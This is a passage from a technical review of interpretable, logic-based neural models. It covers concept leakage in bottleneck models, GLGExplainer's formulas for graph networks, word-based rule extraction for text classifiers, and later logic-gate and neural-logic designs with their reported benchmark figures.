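*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) shows the effect on handwritten digits. The concept predictor scored each image for only two concepts, "4" and "5", and a second network used the two scores to decide whether the digit was even or odd. Rounded scores are enough to classify 4s as even and 5s as odd. The other eight digits all get two zeros, and half of them are even. If all digits are equally common, a classifier that uses rounded scores can therefore be right at most 60% of the time.

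The unrounded scores contained much more information. A 9 might get 0.10 for "4" because the shapes are similar, while a 0 gets 0.01. The second network can learn what such small differences mean. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), the scores carry this information because computing a few of them projects the images onto a space with fewer dimensions while preserving some of their structure.

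Earlier work had found leakage in models that learn concepts and classes together, where the class error can change the concept scores. The 2021 experiments found leakage even without joint training. Concepts chosen at random also leaked information, and the amount increased with the number of concepts.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

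I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the class, ĉ the unrounded scores and c the rounded ones. H is again entropy, here the uncertainty about the class that remains once the values after the bar are known. In the digit example, the rounded scores settle the parity of 4s and 5s and leave one bit of uncertainty for the other 80% of images, so H(y | c) is 0.8 bits. If the unrounded scores settled every case, the leakage would be the full 0.8 bits.

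### Why rounding does not remove all of it

High fidelity is some evidence that the bird network makes little use of the differences that rounding removes.

It is no evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), a bottleneck that learns its concepts separately and rounds them before classification cannot leak by definition. Saralajew and colleagues disagree in the case of species labels, because a row of zeros and ones can itself identify the species. They tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained only on a model's concept scores:

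| labels used to train the bottleneck model | probe on unrounded scores | probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|
| one set for each species | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| one set for each photograph | 57.2% | 52.1% |

With species labels, rounding the scores to zeros and ones removed almost none of the class information, because the predictor had learned to give each bird the typical features of its species. Measuring fidelity can't reveal this, since the formula and the network take the same misleading scores as input.

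The audit also tested where this information came from. When the concept predictor could use the whole image, a probe on its scores identified 72% of the birds. With patches of 33, 17 and 9 pixels, the figure fell to 43%, 32% and 16%. Most of the class information in the scores therefore came from outside a small patch. Concept accuracy also fell, from 96% to 90%, 84% and 76%, because a patch of 9 pixels, for example, is too small to show the shape of a wing.

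Training the 33-pixel model on concepts and species together raised the probe's species accuracy from 43% to 55%, but lowered the accuracy of the concept scores it relied on from 90% to 71%.

Concept embedding models, which Barbiero and others introduced in 2022, give the classifier a list of numbers for each concept as well as a score. The one in the audit identified 76.9% of the birds, while a probe on its scores identified 69.7%. Blurring the body part that a concept refers to lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A rule based on the scores would miss most of what caused these changes.

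### Remedies, and a defence of leakage

The most direct remedy is to train on labels for each photograph. In the audit, this made the scores depend more on the right body parts but also made them less informative about the species. For the 33-pixel model, the probe's accuracy fell from 43% to 25%. Better annotations might recover some of the loss.

Other methods change the training objective. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) penalise the mutual information between the image and the concept scores, while preserving the information that the scores carry about the class. This should discard irrelevant detail, such as the background. It is less clear that it prevents leakage of class information, because the method is designed to keep that information. Only the concept labels then train each score to match its named concept, and species-level labels do this badly.

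Several recent methods instead encourage each score to depend on the right region of the image, for example by comparing it with typical examples of a body part. Saralajew and colleagues point out that these methods don't guarantee this. One of these methods, from 2026, computes its concepts on separate parts of an image, but treats each bird photograph as a single part.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues, in Saralajew and colleagues' summary, that a model with an incomplete set of concepts may need leakage to be accurate and to respond well to corrections. The 37.5% accuracy suggests that the bird concepts are incomplete. The argument is persuasive for someone who mainly wants correct predictions, but it doesn't help someone who reads the rules, because a formula has terms only for the named concepts, not for whatever else their scores contain.

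### Concepts named by a vision-language model

Marking 312 attributes in 11,788 photographs takes about 3.7 million judgements. A vision-language model such as CLIP, which has learned to match images with text, could replace this work by scoring how well each photograph fits a phrase such as "a bird with grey legs". Bottleneck models that get their concepts this way need no human concept labels, and an entropy network could extract rules from the scores as usual.

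High concept accuracy would not be enough to make such rules trustworthy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that even accurately predicted concepts can leak, meaning that their scores contain class information that the concepts themselves lack. Its test ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class. It then trains one classifier on the predicted scores of the weakest concepts and another on their true values, and repeats this as it adds stronger concepts. If the classifier trained on predicted scores does better, the scores leak.

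There is evidence that automatic scores depend too little on the right part of the image. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, treat this as an unsolved problem. Saralajew and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Jeon and colleagues deleted the region of the image that a concept refers to. In bottleneck models without human concept labels, the concept scores kept 87% to 90% of their value. A score of 0.95 for "grey legs" would then fall only to about 0.84. That rounds to 1, so the formula would still count the bird as having grey legs after its legs were deleted from the picture.

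## Graphs and text: when the concepts are not given

Molecules and social networks usually don't come with a list of named attributes, as the bird photographs did. A molecule is a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and a graph neural network (GNN) classifies it by repeatedly combining each node's values with those of its neighbours. The resulting values have no names, so another method must supply the concepts before an entropy network can be used. In text, the words can serve as concepts.

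### From subgraphs to concepts

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, introduced GLGExplainer, which extracts formulas from a GNN that has already finished training. It works in five steps:

1. A local explainer called PGExplainer gives each edge of a graph a weight for how likely it is to have mattered to the GNN's prediction. A threshold removes the weak edges, and each connected piece that remains is one subgraph.
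2. A second GNN turns each subgraph into ten numbers, which makes it a point in a ten-dimensional space.
3. The same space contains a few further points called prototypes. They start in random positions, and training moves them. Each subgraph belongs to its nearest prototype.
4. Each prototype serves as a concept. Its value for a graph is 1 if at least one of the graph's subgraphs belongs to it, and 0 otherwise.
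5. An entropy network learns to predict the GNN's output from these concepts, and its truth table gives a formula for each class.

In step 3, let dᵢ be the distance from a subgraph to prototype i, and let ε be a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The subgraph's share in prototype i is

sᵢ = rᵢ / (r₁ + … + rₘ), where rᵢ = (dᵢ² + 1)/(dᵢ² + ε)

The value of r is close to 1 for a distant prototype and very large for a very near one. If the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.1, 2 and 4, the values of r are about 11, 1.5 and 1.25, and the shares are 0.80, 0.11 and 0.09.

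The network then replaces the largest share with 1 and the others with 0. This step has no useful gradient, so training uses the original shares to compute the gradients. The entropy network therefore receives exactly the zeros and ones that appear in its truth table, and two graphs with the same row always get the same prediction. This removes the rounding errors that affected the formulas for patients and political regimes.

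When Azzolin and colleagues removed this step, the entropy network still matched the GNN's predictions well, but its formulas became much less faithful. Penalizing the entropy of the shares worked less well than the hard assignment.

Step 4 also discards information. A molecule with two nitro groups gets the same row as a molecule with one, and the row doesn't record how the subgraphs connect to each other.

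The training loss has three terms. The first measures how badly the entropy network predicts the GNN's output, and gives less weight to graphs whose output it already predicts confidently. The second pulls each prototype towards at least one subgraph, and the third pulls each subgraph towards at least one prototype. No term requires the subgraphs in a group to look alike.

### Why the entropy penalty is missing

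Azzolin and colleagues left out the entropy penalty, arguing that training the whole system together already favours concepts that predict the class and that the hard assignment already gives each subgraph a single concept.

The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the penalty limits how many concepts a class depends on, whereas the hard assignment limits how many concepts a subgraph belongs to. A graph with three different subgraphs can still have three active concepts, and a class can still depend on all of them.

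A better reason is that there was little left to select. The political-regime network had 82 input concepts, but GLGExplainer used between two and six prototypes. Azzolin and colleagues picked the smallest number that gave satisfactory results on validation data, which limited the length of the formulas before the entropy network received any data. They acknowledge that they use the entropy layer only to extract formulas from a truth table. The results for graphs are therefore evidence for the extraction procedure, but they do not show whether the entropy penalty selects good concepts.

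### Shapes, molecules and hospital contacts

The first of the three datasets, BAMultiShapes, consists of 1,000 artificial graphs. Each is a random network to which Azzolin and colleagues attached some combination of a house, a grid and a wheel. Class 1 contains the graphs with exactly two different shapes, and class 0 contains those with none, one or all three.

With six prototypes, P₀ to P₅, the printed formula for class 0 is

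class 0 ↔ P₀ ∨ P₁ ∨ P₃ ∨ P₄ ∨ P₅

The printed version leaves out all negated concepts, so "P₃" means "P₃ and none of the other five". The formula for class 1 has nine conjunctions, eight of them pairs such as P₃ ∧ P₄. The full formula has 54 terms, although "exactly two of three shapes" needs only nine terms.

The ninth conjunction is P₂ alone. The subgraphs in this group contain at least two shapes each, and they occur only in class 1. Each subgraph is a connected piece, so either the shapes touched or PGExplainer kept the edges between them. P₂ therefore already contains most of the answer, and the formula adds little to it. The prototypes learned from the GNN's predictions, which makes such a concept unsurprising. (Leakage in the bird data was similar, in that the concept scores already contained information about the species.)

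The formulas assign graphs with all three shapes to class 1, although these graphs belong to class 0. The GNN makes the same mistake and misclassified every such graph in the training data. Someone who knew the correct rule could have found this error by reading the formulas.

The second dataset, Mutagenicity, contains 4,337 molecules, some of which cause genetic mutations. GLGExplainer used two prototypes, P₁ for the nitro group NO₂ and P₀ for everything else. The formula for mutagenic molecules is P₁ ∨ (P₀ ∧ P₁), which reduces to P₁, or "contains NO₂". This is consistent with the known association between nitro groups and mutations.

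However, Azzolin and colleagues chose the threshold in step 1 to make PGExplainer's subgraphs match the known motifs as closely as possible, so the subgraphs were likely to contain nitro groups from the start. Molecules with three or more fused rings also tend to be more mutagenic, but neither prototype represents these rings.

The third dataset comes from a geriatric ward in Lyon, where sensors recorded face-to-face contacts over four days in 2010. Each of its 1,760 graphs shows a doctor or nurse and the people up to three contacts away during a five-minute period. The GNN classifies the person at the centre as a doctor or a nurse without being given that person's role.

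With four prototypes, the formulas are P₀ ∨ P₁ ∨ P₃ for one class and P₂ for the other. Neither formula could require two concepts together, because each graph has at most one active concept. Azzolin and colleagues removed every subgraph that did not include the person at the centre, and only one connected piece of a graph can include that person. The formulas therefore just list which prototypes go with which class. Only the artificial shapes tested whether GLGExplainer can find a combination of concepts.

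### Fidelity, accuracy and purity

These are the mean results on test data, with the GNN's own accuracy for comparison:

| dataset | GNN accuracy | fidelity | accuracy of formulas | concept purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 99% | 96% | 96% | 87% |
| Mutagenicity | 86% | 81% | 79% | 100% |
| hospital contacts | 86% | 85% | 85% | 78% |

"Fidelity" here means the share of graphs on which the entropy network, not its formula, gives the same answer as the GNN, which differs from its meaning in the earlier experiments. The third column compares the formulas with the true classes, so no column compares the formulas with the GNN. Based on the two accuracies alone, the formulas and the GNN could agree on anywhere from 65% to 93% of the molecules in Mutagenicity.

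Azzolin and colleagues argue that GLGExplainer describes the GNN rather than the true classes, because fidelity exceeds accuracy on all three training sets. But fidelity measures the entropy network and accuracy measures its formulas, so the gap could also mean that the formulas are worse than the network. The mistake with the three shapes is stronger evidence for their claim.

Concept purity is the share of a prototype's subgraphs that have its most common label. For BAMultiShapes and Mutagenicity, the labels are the known shapes and motifs, plus "others" for the rest. This makes the 100% purity for Mutagenicity less impressive, because a group of unrelated fragments counts as pure if they are all labelled "others". For the hospital data, the labels record who takes part in the contact, such as a nurse and a patient. Only the seven most common combinations have their own labels.

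### When the local explainer is wrong

GLGExplainer uses only the parts of a graph that PGExplainer keeps. If the GNN's prediction depends on a ring but PGExplainer keeps only the nitro group beside it, no prototype can represent the ring.

The threshold can also cause errors. For the artificial shapes and the hospital contacts, Azzolin and colleagues sorted the edge weights and cut the list at the first drop of at least 40%. With weights of 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.38, this keeps the first three edges. If the weights decline gradually, the cut may come too late and leave two separate shapes in one subgraph.

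Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that fidelity depends on the quality of the local explanations. If the subgraphs show no pattern that differs between the classes, the entropy network cannot imitate the GNN. They therefore suggest using low fidelity as a sign of poor local explanations.

Such a test would catch only some of the errors. If nearly all molecules with the ring also have the nitro group, the formula "mutagenic ↔ NO₂" will match the GNN's predictions even though the GNN relies on the ring. In the same way, a rule about black bills can match a network that uses only the legs.

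Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogicXGNN*, tested GLGExplainer more strictly. A user doesn't see the ten-dimensional space, only example subgraphs that stand for the prototypes. The researchers therefore applied the rules to the subgraphs shown to the user and counted how often this gave the GNN's answer. A graph that satisfied no rule, or the rules of several classes, counted as an error. They ran the same test on their own method, LogicXGNN:

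| dataset | GLGExplainer | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 31% | 83% |
| Mutagenicity | 39% | 81% |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 10% | 74% |
| BBBP (molecules) | no rules found | 85% |
| IMDB (film actors) | 0% | 74% |

On the first two datasets, the original fidelity figures were 96% and 81%. Part of the drop comes from testing the formula instead of the entropy network, and part from replacing a group of subgraphs with one example. On Mutagenicity, one displayed subgraph was part of another that appeared in the rule for the opposite class, so any molecule containing the larger subgraph could satisfy both rules.

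Geng and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so an independent replication would be useful. Lu, Mills and colleagues (2025) report the same low figures in *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction*, but they copied them from Geng and colleagues. They also criticise GLGExplainer for depending so heavily on the local explainer.

Neither of the newer methods uses a local explainer or the entropy layer. LogicXGNN defines a concept by the exact pattern of connections around a node and a few of the GNN's internal values, rounded to 0 or 1, and uses decision trees to find the rules. TreeX, by Lu and colleagues, groups parts of graphs by the GNN's internal values and learns weighted rules that reproduce its numerical output. One can then switch off a rule and see how the reproduced output changes. TreeX matched the GNN's answer for 89%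 of the artificial graphs and 80% of the molecules in Mutagenicity.

### Words as concepts

Text seems easier because its words can serve as named concepts. *Extending Logic Explained Networks to Text Classification* (Jain, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) applies the entropy network to questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, to predict tags such as "C#" or "Python". Each word is a concept, and its score is higher if it is frequent in the question and rare in others.

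As with the birds, the original rule for a single example contains every concept that the mask keeps, here with a NOT for each missing word. Jain and colleagues show what can go wrong with a question about which .NET collection to use. The network correctly predicts the tag "C#", and the extracted rule is

¬C# ∧ .NET

The rule accurately describes the question, which mentions .NET but not C#. It is misleading as an explanation, because the absence of "C#" made the tag less likely. The entropy layer's scores measure how important a word is, but not whether its presence or absence helped the prediction.

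Their improved version, LENp, tests each term by flipping it. LENp adds the word if it is missing, or removes it if it is present, and runs the model again. If the probability of the tag falls, the term is "good" and stays in the rule; otherwise it is "bad" and LENp removes it. Adding "C#" to the question makes the tag more likely, so LENp removes ¬C# and leaves ".NET".

Flipping one word at a time can fail when either of two words is enough. Suppose a question contains both "C#" and ".NET", and the network is equally confident with one or both. Removing either word alone doesn't change its confidence, so LENp would discard both and leave an empty rule. This problem doesn't arise with AND or XOR, where flipping any one term changes the answer.

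LENp also changes the way rules for single questions combine into a rule for the tag. The older procedure adds them one by one, while LENp tries every combination of the k most common rules and keeps the most accurate combination. With k = 10, there are 1,023 combinations to test, so Jain and colleagues recommend keeping k small.

### The comparison with LIME

Jain and colleagues compared LENp with the original LEN and two versions of LIME, which scores each word's importance. All four methods explained the same random forest, so the two networks imitated another model, as in one of the intensive care experiments. The comparison covered the tags C#, Java and Python.

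To measure faithfulness, the researchers flipped words in order of importance, starting with the one that the explanation ranked highest, and recorded the forest's prediction after each flip. The area under the resulting curve lies between 0 and 1. A small area means that the first few flips were enough to destroy the prediction, so the explanation had found the words that mattered. The averages over 100 explanations were:

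| method | area under the curve |
|---|---|
| LENp | 0.05 |
| LIME, continuous word scores | 0.39 |
| LIME, word scores split into categories | 0.44 |
| original LEN | 0.50 |

The original LEN did worse than LIME, which suggests that terms like ¬C# were a serious problem. LENp has a large lead partly because it keeps a term only if flipping it lowers a prediction, and the test gives higher scores to explanations whose terms lower the prediction when flipped.

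A second test measured how much an explanation changes when the word scores change by at most 0.02. Both versions of LEN scored 0, meaning no change, while LIME scored about 1.4. A method that rounds its inputs can easily achieve this stability, because such small changes rarely move a score across the threshold. Stability also doesn't make an explanation correct, since the original LEN was as stable as LENp.

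The third test was closer to practical use. Jain and colleagues planted two meaningless words in the training data, mostly in questions about C#, so that the model would learn to rely on them. They then checked whether the rule for the whole tag showed this reliance. When each planted word appeared in 30% of C# questions, LENp's rule showed it in 80% of runs, compared with 10% for the original LEN and 5% for the better version of LIME. With a stronger bias, the figures rose to 95%, 55% and 25%.

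### What 26 people made of the rules

Jain and colleagues also asked 26 students and researchers to use the explanations, a step the 2021 experiments did not include. Thirteen had experience in machine learning, ten in computer science, and three in neither.

For single predictions, the respondents found LIME's scores and LENp's rules about equally easy to understand, with LIME slightly ahead. The rules did better as descriptions of a whole classifier. In one task, a model had wrongly learned to associate the word "add" with C#, and the respondents had to find the word the model should ignore. Of the 26 respondents, 22 succeeded with LENp's rules and 16 with LIME. In another task, they had to choose which of two classifiers would work better on new data. Nineteen chose correctly with the rules and 13 with LIME, the number expected from guessing.

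These results are encouraging, but the difference was only six people in each task, and most of the participants were used to reading technical notation. The survey also did not test whether participants could predict the model's answer to a new question.

### The names behind the terms

The respondents could recognise "add" as a mistake because they knew what the word meant and that it has no special connection to C#. A reader cannot judge a term such as P₃ in this way until someone has looked at examples of it and decided what they have in common, and that person may see the pattern they expected to find.

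High fidelity does not show that the chosen name is right. Azzolin and colleagues repeated their experiment with different numbers of prototypes and measured both fidelity and purity on validation data:

| prototypes | BAMultiShapes: fidelity | BAMultiShapes: purity | hospital: fidelity | hospital: purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 42% | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 93% | 73% | 89% | 80% |
| 6 | 95% | 84% | 89% | 77% |
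| 8 | 95% | 91% | 88% | 70% |

With two prototypes, the groups were too mixed to be named accurately after a single shape. The entropy network still imitated the GNN almost as well as it did with eight prototypes.

Words don't have this problem, because anyone can check whether a question contains "add". But a word's score doesn't capture how the question uses it. "How do I convert Java to Python?" and "How do I convert Python to Java?" contain the same words, so they get the same scores, and no formula over these concepts can distinguish them. Jain and colleagues did not test models that read words in order. For those models, they propose extracting concepts from the model's internal values. A person would then have to name these concepts, as with the prototypes.

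One could test such names by asking people which of them apply to new examples. If people's answers often differ from the model's assignments, the formula will mislead them even if its fidelity is perfect.

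## Later designs: logic inside the network, and explanations with proofs

An entropy network's formula can give a different prediction from the network because it is extracted from rounded scores after training and leaves out concepts that still influence the network's prediction. To address this, some later researchers built networks that compute the prediction with logical operations, so that the rule is part of the model. Others kept ordinary networks and proved, for one input at a time, that a few of the input's values are enough to determine the prediction.

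### A new rule for every example

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, took a step towards the first kind with the Deep Concept Reasoner. Like the concept embedding models tested on birds, it represents each concept with a score and a list of numbers called an embedding. It uses the embeddings to build a rule and the scores to evaluate it.

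For each example and class, two small neural networks take the embeddings as input. The first outputs a role φ for each concept, which is 1 if the concept should appear as it is and 0 if it should be negated. The second outputs a relevance ψ for each concept, which is 1 if the concept belongs in the rule and 0 otherwise. The rule joins the relevant concepts or their negations with AND.

All these values can be fractions, so the reasoner uses fuzzy logic, which allows any degree of truth between 0 and 1. In the version used here, NOT x is 1 − x, AND is the minimum and OR is the maximum. For a concept with score c, the truth of its term is

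t = min(max(1 − φ, c), max(φ, 1 − c))

and the prediction is the minimum of max(1 − ψ, t) over all concepts. An irrelevant concept contributes a value near 1, which rarely affects a minimum.

Barbiero and colleagues illustrate this with bananas, which are yellow and not round but can be soft or hard. With fractions chosen here for illustration, the calculation is:

| concept | score c | role φ | relevance ψ | t | max(1 − ψ, t) |
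|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| soft | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| round | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| yellow | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The minimum is 0.8, so the model predicts a banana, and the rounded rule is ¬round ∧ yellow.

The rule computes the prediction, so the two can disagree only through rounding. For the rules that Barbiero and colleagues print, the rounded and fuzzy versions gave different answers in at most 0.02% of cases.

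However, the networks that choose the rule are as hard to interpret as any others. Suppose two birds both score 1 for "black bill" and "crest". The reasoner could assign bill ∧ crest, which is true, to the first bird and bill ∧ ¬crest, which is false, to the second. Each rule matches its bird's prediction, but the reader can't learn from either one why two birds with the same concepts got different rules.

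This freedom also improves accuracy. In one artificial task, the class is whether two random vectors point in the same direction. The two concepts record only how each vector lies relative to a fixed reference vector, which isn't enough to determine the class. On this task and one with photographs of faces, the reasoner scored up to 25% higher than interpretable models on a measure of ranking quality. The extra information must have come from the embeddings, through the choice of rule. This resembles concept leakage, except that the information passes through the rule instead of the scores.

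Barbiero and colleagues describe a whole class by rounding the rules of the training examples and joining them with OR. They acknowledge that the combined rule may not match the model's reasoning. No formula over rounded concepts could give different answers for the two birds above.

The reasoner was right for 97.4% of pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum, compared with 97.2% to 98.0% for four systems that had the rules of addition from the start. Its joined rules covered all 100 pairs of digits correctly, but there was also one wrong rule (3 + 6 = 8), which came from a single example. Because the individual digits had no labels, the researchers had to work out which learned concept stood for which digit.

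The rules can contain unnecessary terms. In another artificial task, three concepts give the signs of three hidden numbers, and the class depends only on the sum of the first two. The printed rules nevertheless require all three concepts. A likely cause is a setting that controls how many concepts count as relevant. Barbiero and colleagues set it to 100, and by their formula every concept then has a relevance above 0.5 if there are fewer than 100 of them. (The average rule for faces had only one term out of three, which doesn't fit, so the software may select terms differently.)

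Barbiero and colleagues compared the reasoner with a ReLU network, another member of the LEN family, but not with an entropy network. They changed the inputs slightly without changing the prediction and measured how much the explanation changed. On XOR, the reasoner scored 0, meaning no change, and the ReLU network scored 0.94, with a 95% confidence interval of ±1.30. Because that interval is so wide, the ReLU network may have been almost as stable.

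### Logic gates between concepts and classes

*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) uses the same logical operations for every example. It adds a layer of logic gates to a concept bottleneck model, between the concepts and the classes. Each unit in this layer takes two concepts as input and learns which gate to apply. Two true-or-false inputs have four combinations, and a gate can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates.

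To train the gates by gradient descent, Vemuri and colleagues replace each one with a formula that also accepts fractions. Here are four of them, with their outputs for three pairs of concept scores a and b:

| gate | formula | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a AND b | ab | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| a OR b | a + b − ab | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| a XOR b | a + b − 2ab | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
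| a implies b | 1 − a + ab | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

The XOR gate avoids the rounding problem of the network that computes |c₁ − c₂|. Its formula can be rearranged as

a + b − 2ab = ½ − ½(1 − 2a)(1 − 2b)

which is above ½ exactly when one score is above ½ and the other below. The gate therefore always agrees with XOR on the rounded scores. The other gates do not have this property. Scores of 0.7 and 0.7 both round to true, but the AND gate's output of 0.49 rounds to false.

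A unit can also use more than one gate. It learns 16 weights that add up to 1, multiplies each gate's output by that gate's weight, and passes on the largest result. If XOR has weight 0.6 and AND has weight 0.4, the unit outputs 0.6 when exactly one concept is true and 0.4 when both are. A reader told that the unit computes XOR would expect 0 in the second case. The entropy layer's gradual scores cause a similar mismatch.

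A linear layer then adds up the units' outputs, weighting them differently for each class. The bird model has 250 units, so up to 250 small formulas can contribute to each species' score. Vemuri and colleagues display those with the largest weights. One such formula for the grasshopper sparrow is "grey as main colour XOR olive belly".

Chance strongly influences which formulas appear. Vemuri and colleagues found that random pairs of concepts worked as well as learned pairs, so they used random ones. The 312 bird attributes form 48,516 pairs, and 250 units can cover only about 0.5% of them. A model with different random pairs would have to use a different formula for the sparrow.

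They tested the design on birds (CUB), 50 kinds of animal (AwA2) and 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100):

| model | CUB | AwA2 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard bottleneck, linear layer | 75.20% | 88.81% | 55.39% |
| bottleneck with a neural network on top | 72.63% | 89.15% | 65.00% |
| LogicCBM, 16 gates | 81.13% | 90.04% | 68.46% |
| LogicCBM, 8 simpler gates | 63.32% | 86.39% | 59.45% |

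The full model was the most accurate on all three datasets, even when compared with five other kinds of bottleneck model. Vemuri and colleagues attribute the drop in the last row to the loss of the more expressive gates. That can't be the whole explanation, because a linear layer can rebuild XOR as a + b − 2(a AND b), and the smaller set includes a, b and a AND b. On birds and AwA2, the 8-gate model also did worse than the standard bottleneck, which has no gates. Training difficulties or too few units may have contributed.

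Some of the accuracy on birds probably comes from concept leakage, in which the predicted concept scores carry extra information about the class. Vemuri and colleagues also trained the logic layer directly on the true concepts, without an image network, and it identified 64% of the birds, compared with 81% when it used predicted scores. Without leakage, the true concepts should be at least as useful as the predicted ones. Giving concept errors 100 times as much weight during training, which forces the scores closer to their labels, lowered accuracy from 81.55% to 41.9%.

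The 64% figure comes from the paper's only comparison with a LEN. That LEN was a ψ network, which identified 51% of the birds from the same true concepts. The result is weak evidence of how an entropy network would compare, because severe pruning limits how many concepts a ψ network can use.

Vemuri and colleagues also compared their model with the Deep Concept Reasoner. Both models learned XOR correctly, the LogicCBM with 16 parameters and the reasoner with 180. On images of simple shapes with known rules, such as "a sphere or a cone but not both", the LogicCBM made no errors and the reasoner made between 0.4% and 1.7%. The LogicCBM's formulas were also shorter, partly because they can use ⊕ as a single symbol. In disjunctive normal form, the XOR of three concepts has 12 terms for either model.

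Stacking layers of gates allows longer formulas, but this has not worked well so far. In bird classification, accuracy fell from 81.55% with one layer to 77.62% with two and 58.76% with three, although the deeper models also had fewer units per layer.

### Neural Logic Networks: rules as the final model

*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with one layer of AND units followed by one layer of OR units, instead of the mixture of gates and the linear layer. Its structure is therefore already a formula in disjunctive normal form. Training determines which concepts belong in each AND and which ANDs belong in each OR.

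Every connection into an AND unit has a weight A between −1 and 1, which Perreault and colleagues interpret as a probability. A weight of 0.8 for "ball" means that being a ball is necessary with probability 0.8. A negative weight means that the concept's absence may be necessary, and a weight of 0 means that the concept is irrelevant. The unit's output is a product with one factor for each concept:

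AND = a · (product of all factors)

factor = 1 − A(1 − c) if A ≥ 0, and 1 − |A|c if A < 0

Here c is the probability that the concept is present. The bias a covers requirements missing from the data. If the data record only that an object is a ball, and 30% of balls are green, a rule for "green ball" could have "ball" as its only condition and a bias of 0.3. The OR units work similarly:

OR = 1 − (1 − o) · (product of all 1 − Oc)

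The weight O is the probability that an AND is sufficient for the class, and o is the probability that the class occurs when no AND holds.

Fractional weights are still hard to interpret, so the method turns them into −1, 0 or 1 after training. For each weight in turn, it compares the loss for 0 with the loss for 1 (or −1, if the weight is negative) and keeps the value with the lower loss. It then retrains the remaining parameters and deletes connections that don't help.

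Perreault and colleagues give the example of a unit with weights of 0.80 for "ball", −0.65 for "green" and 0.15 for "heavy", which might become 1, −1 and 0. With a bias of 1, the outputs before and after would be:

| object | before | after |
|---|---|---|
| light red ball | 0.85 | 1 |
| light green ball | 0.30 | 0 |
| heavy green ball | 0.35 | 0 |
| heavy red cup | 0.20 | 0 |

The unit now means "a ball that is not green". Unlike extracting a formula from an entropy network, rounding the weights changes the classifier itself. If rounding discards something important, the model becomes less accurate, which ordinary testing can reveal.

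With true-or-false inputs and no uncertainty in the biases, the network computes exactly the formula it represents. For continuous inputs such as blood pressure, it learns thresholds with a gradual transition, so an output can be ambiguous near a threshold. The probabilities are also approximate because the calculation treats units in the same layer as independent, although units such as "heavy green ball" and "bouncy green ball" both depend on whether the object is a green ball.

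The main comparison was with an earlier network of AND and OR units called RRL, which ends in a linear layer. The table gives F1 scores and the average number of rules, with the average terms per rule in brackets:

| dataset | Neural Logic Network: F1 | rules | RRL: F1 | rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tic-tac-toe | 100% | 8.0 (3.0) | 100% | 313.6 (2.0) |
| chess endgames | 99.31% | 9.2 (5.6) | 99.47% | 461.8 (1.6) |
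| kidney disease | 98.08% | 6.8 (2.5) | 98.91% | 35.0 (1.1) |
| Adult (income) | 65.38% | 69.2 (22.5) | 80.31% | 2,855.2 (4.0) |
| balance scale | 57.54% | 94.2 (12.1) | 73.86% | 691.6 (2.6) |

On tic-tac-toe, the Neural Logic Network found exactly the eight ways to win, which the greedy decision trees of Letham and colleagues had missed. On the income data, its accuracy was lower and its formula had roughly 1,560 terms. The balance scale is difficult because it tips towards the side with the larger product of weight and distance, and AND and OR can compare two products only by listing all 625 cases.

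Different rules can fit the same data perfectly. In an early test, a network classified every tic-tac-toe board correctly but replaced the two diagonal rules with "if a diagonal contains no O, X wins". This rule holds for every finished board in the data but not for an empty board. The entropy network's formulas can also fit the data yet fail on cases outside it.

The medical example calls for similar caution. Perreault and colleagues merged the rules from five training runs on 400 patients and selected four that classified every patient correctly. One rule is "if the patient has diabetes, the patient has chronic kidney disease". Many people with diabetes have healthy kidneys, so this rule presumably reflects how the patients came into the dataset. The researchers also measured the perfect score on the same patients they used to choose the rules. They present the rules as suggestions for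 further research.

On a larger dataset of network connections, the method used 24 rules to detect attacks, compared with 37 for an established rule-finding method called Logical Analysis of Data. It had a higher F1 score on the training data (99.73% against 95.94%) but a lower one on test data that included new kinds of attack (81.37% against 84.78%).

Perreault and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slow to train because rounding each weight requires checking the loss over the whole dataset. They compared their method with RRL, decision diagrams and a tree ensemble, but not with entropy networks. A comparison on the intensive care data would be useful, because the entropy network had its lowest fidelity there.

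### Proving an explanation for one prediction

The second response does not require a special network. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) improves a method that Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva published in 2019. The method takes one input and finds an abductive explanation, a set of the input's values that guarantees the network's prediction as long as the other values stay within their permitted ranges. Removing any value from the set would break this guarantee.

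The method finds such a set by elimination:

1. Start with all the values of the input.
2. Release one value, so that it can vary over its whole range.
3. Search for an input that now gets a different prediction.
4. If there is none, leave the value out of the explanation. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining value.

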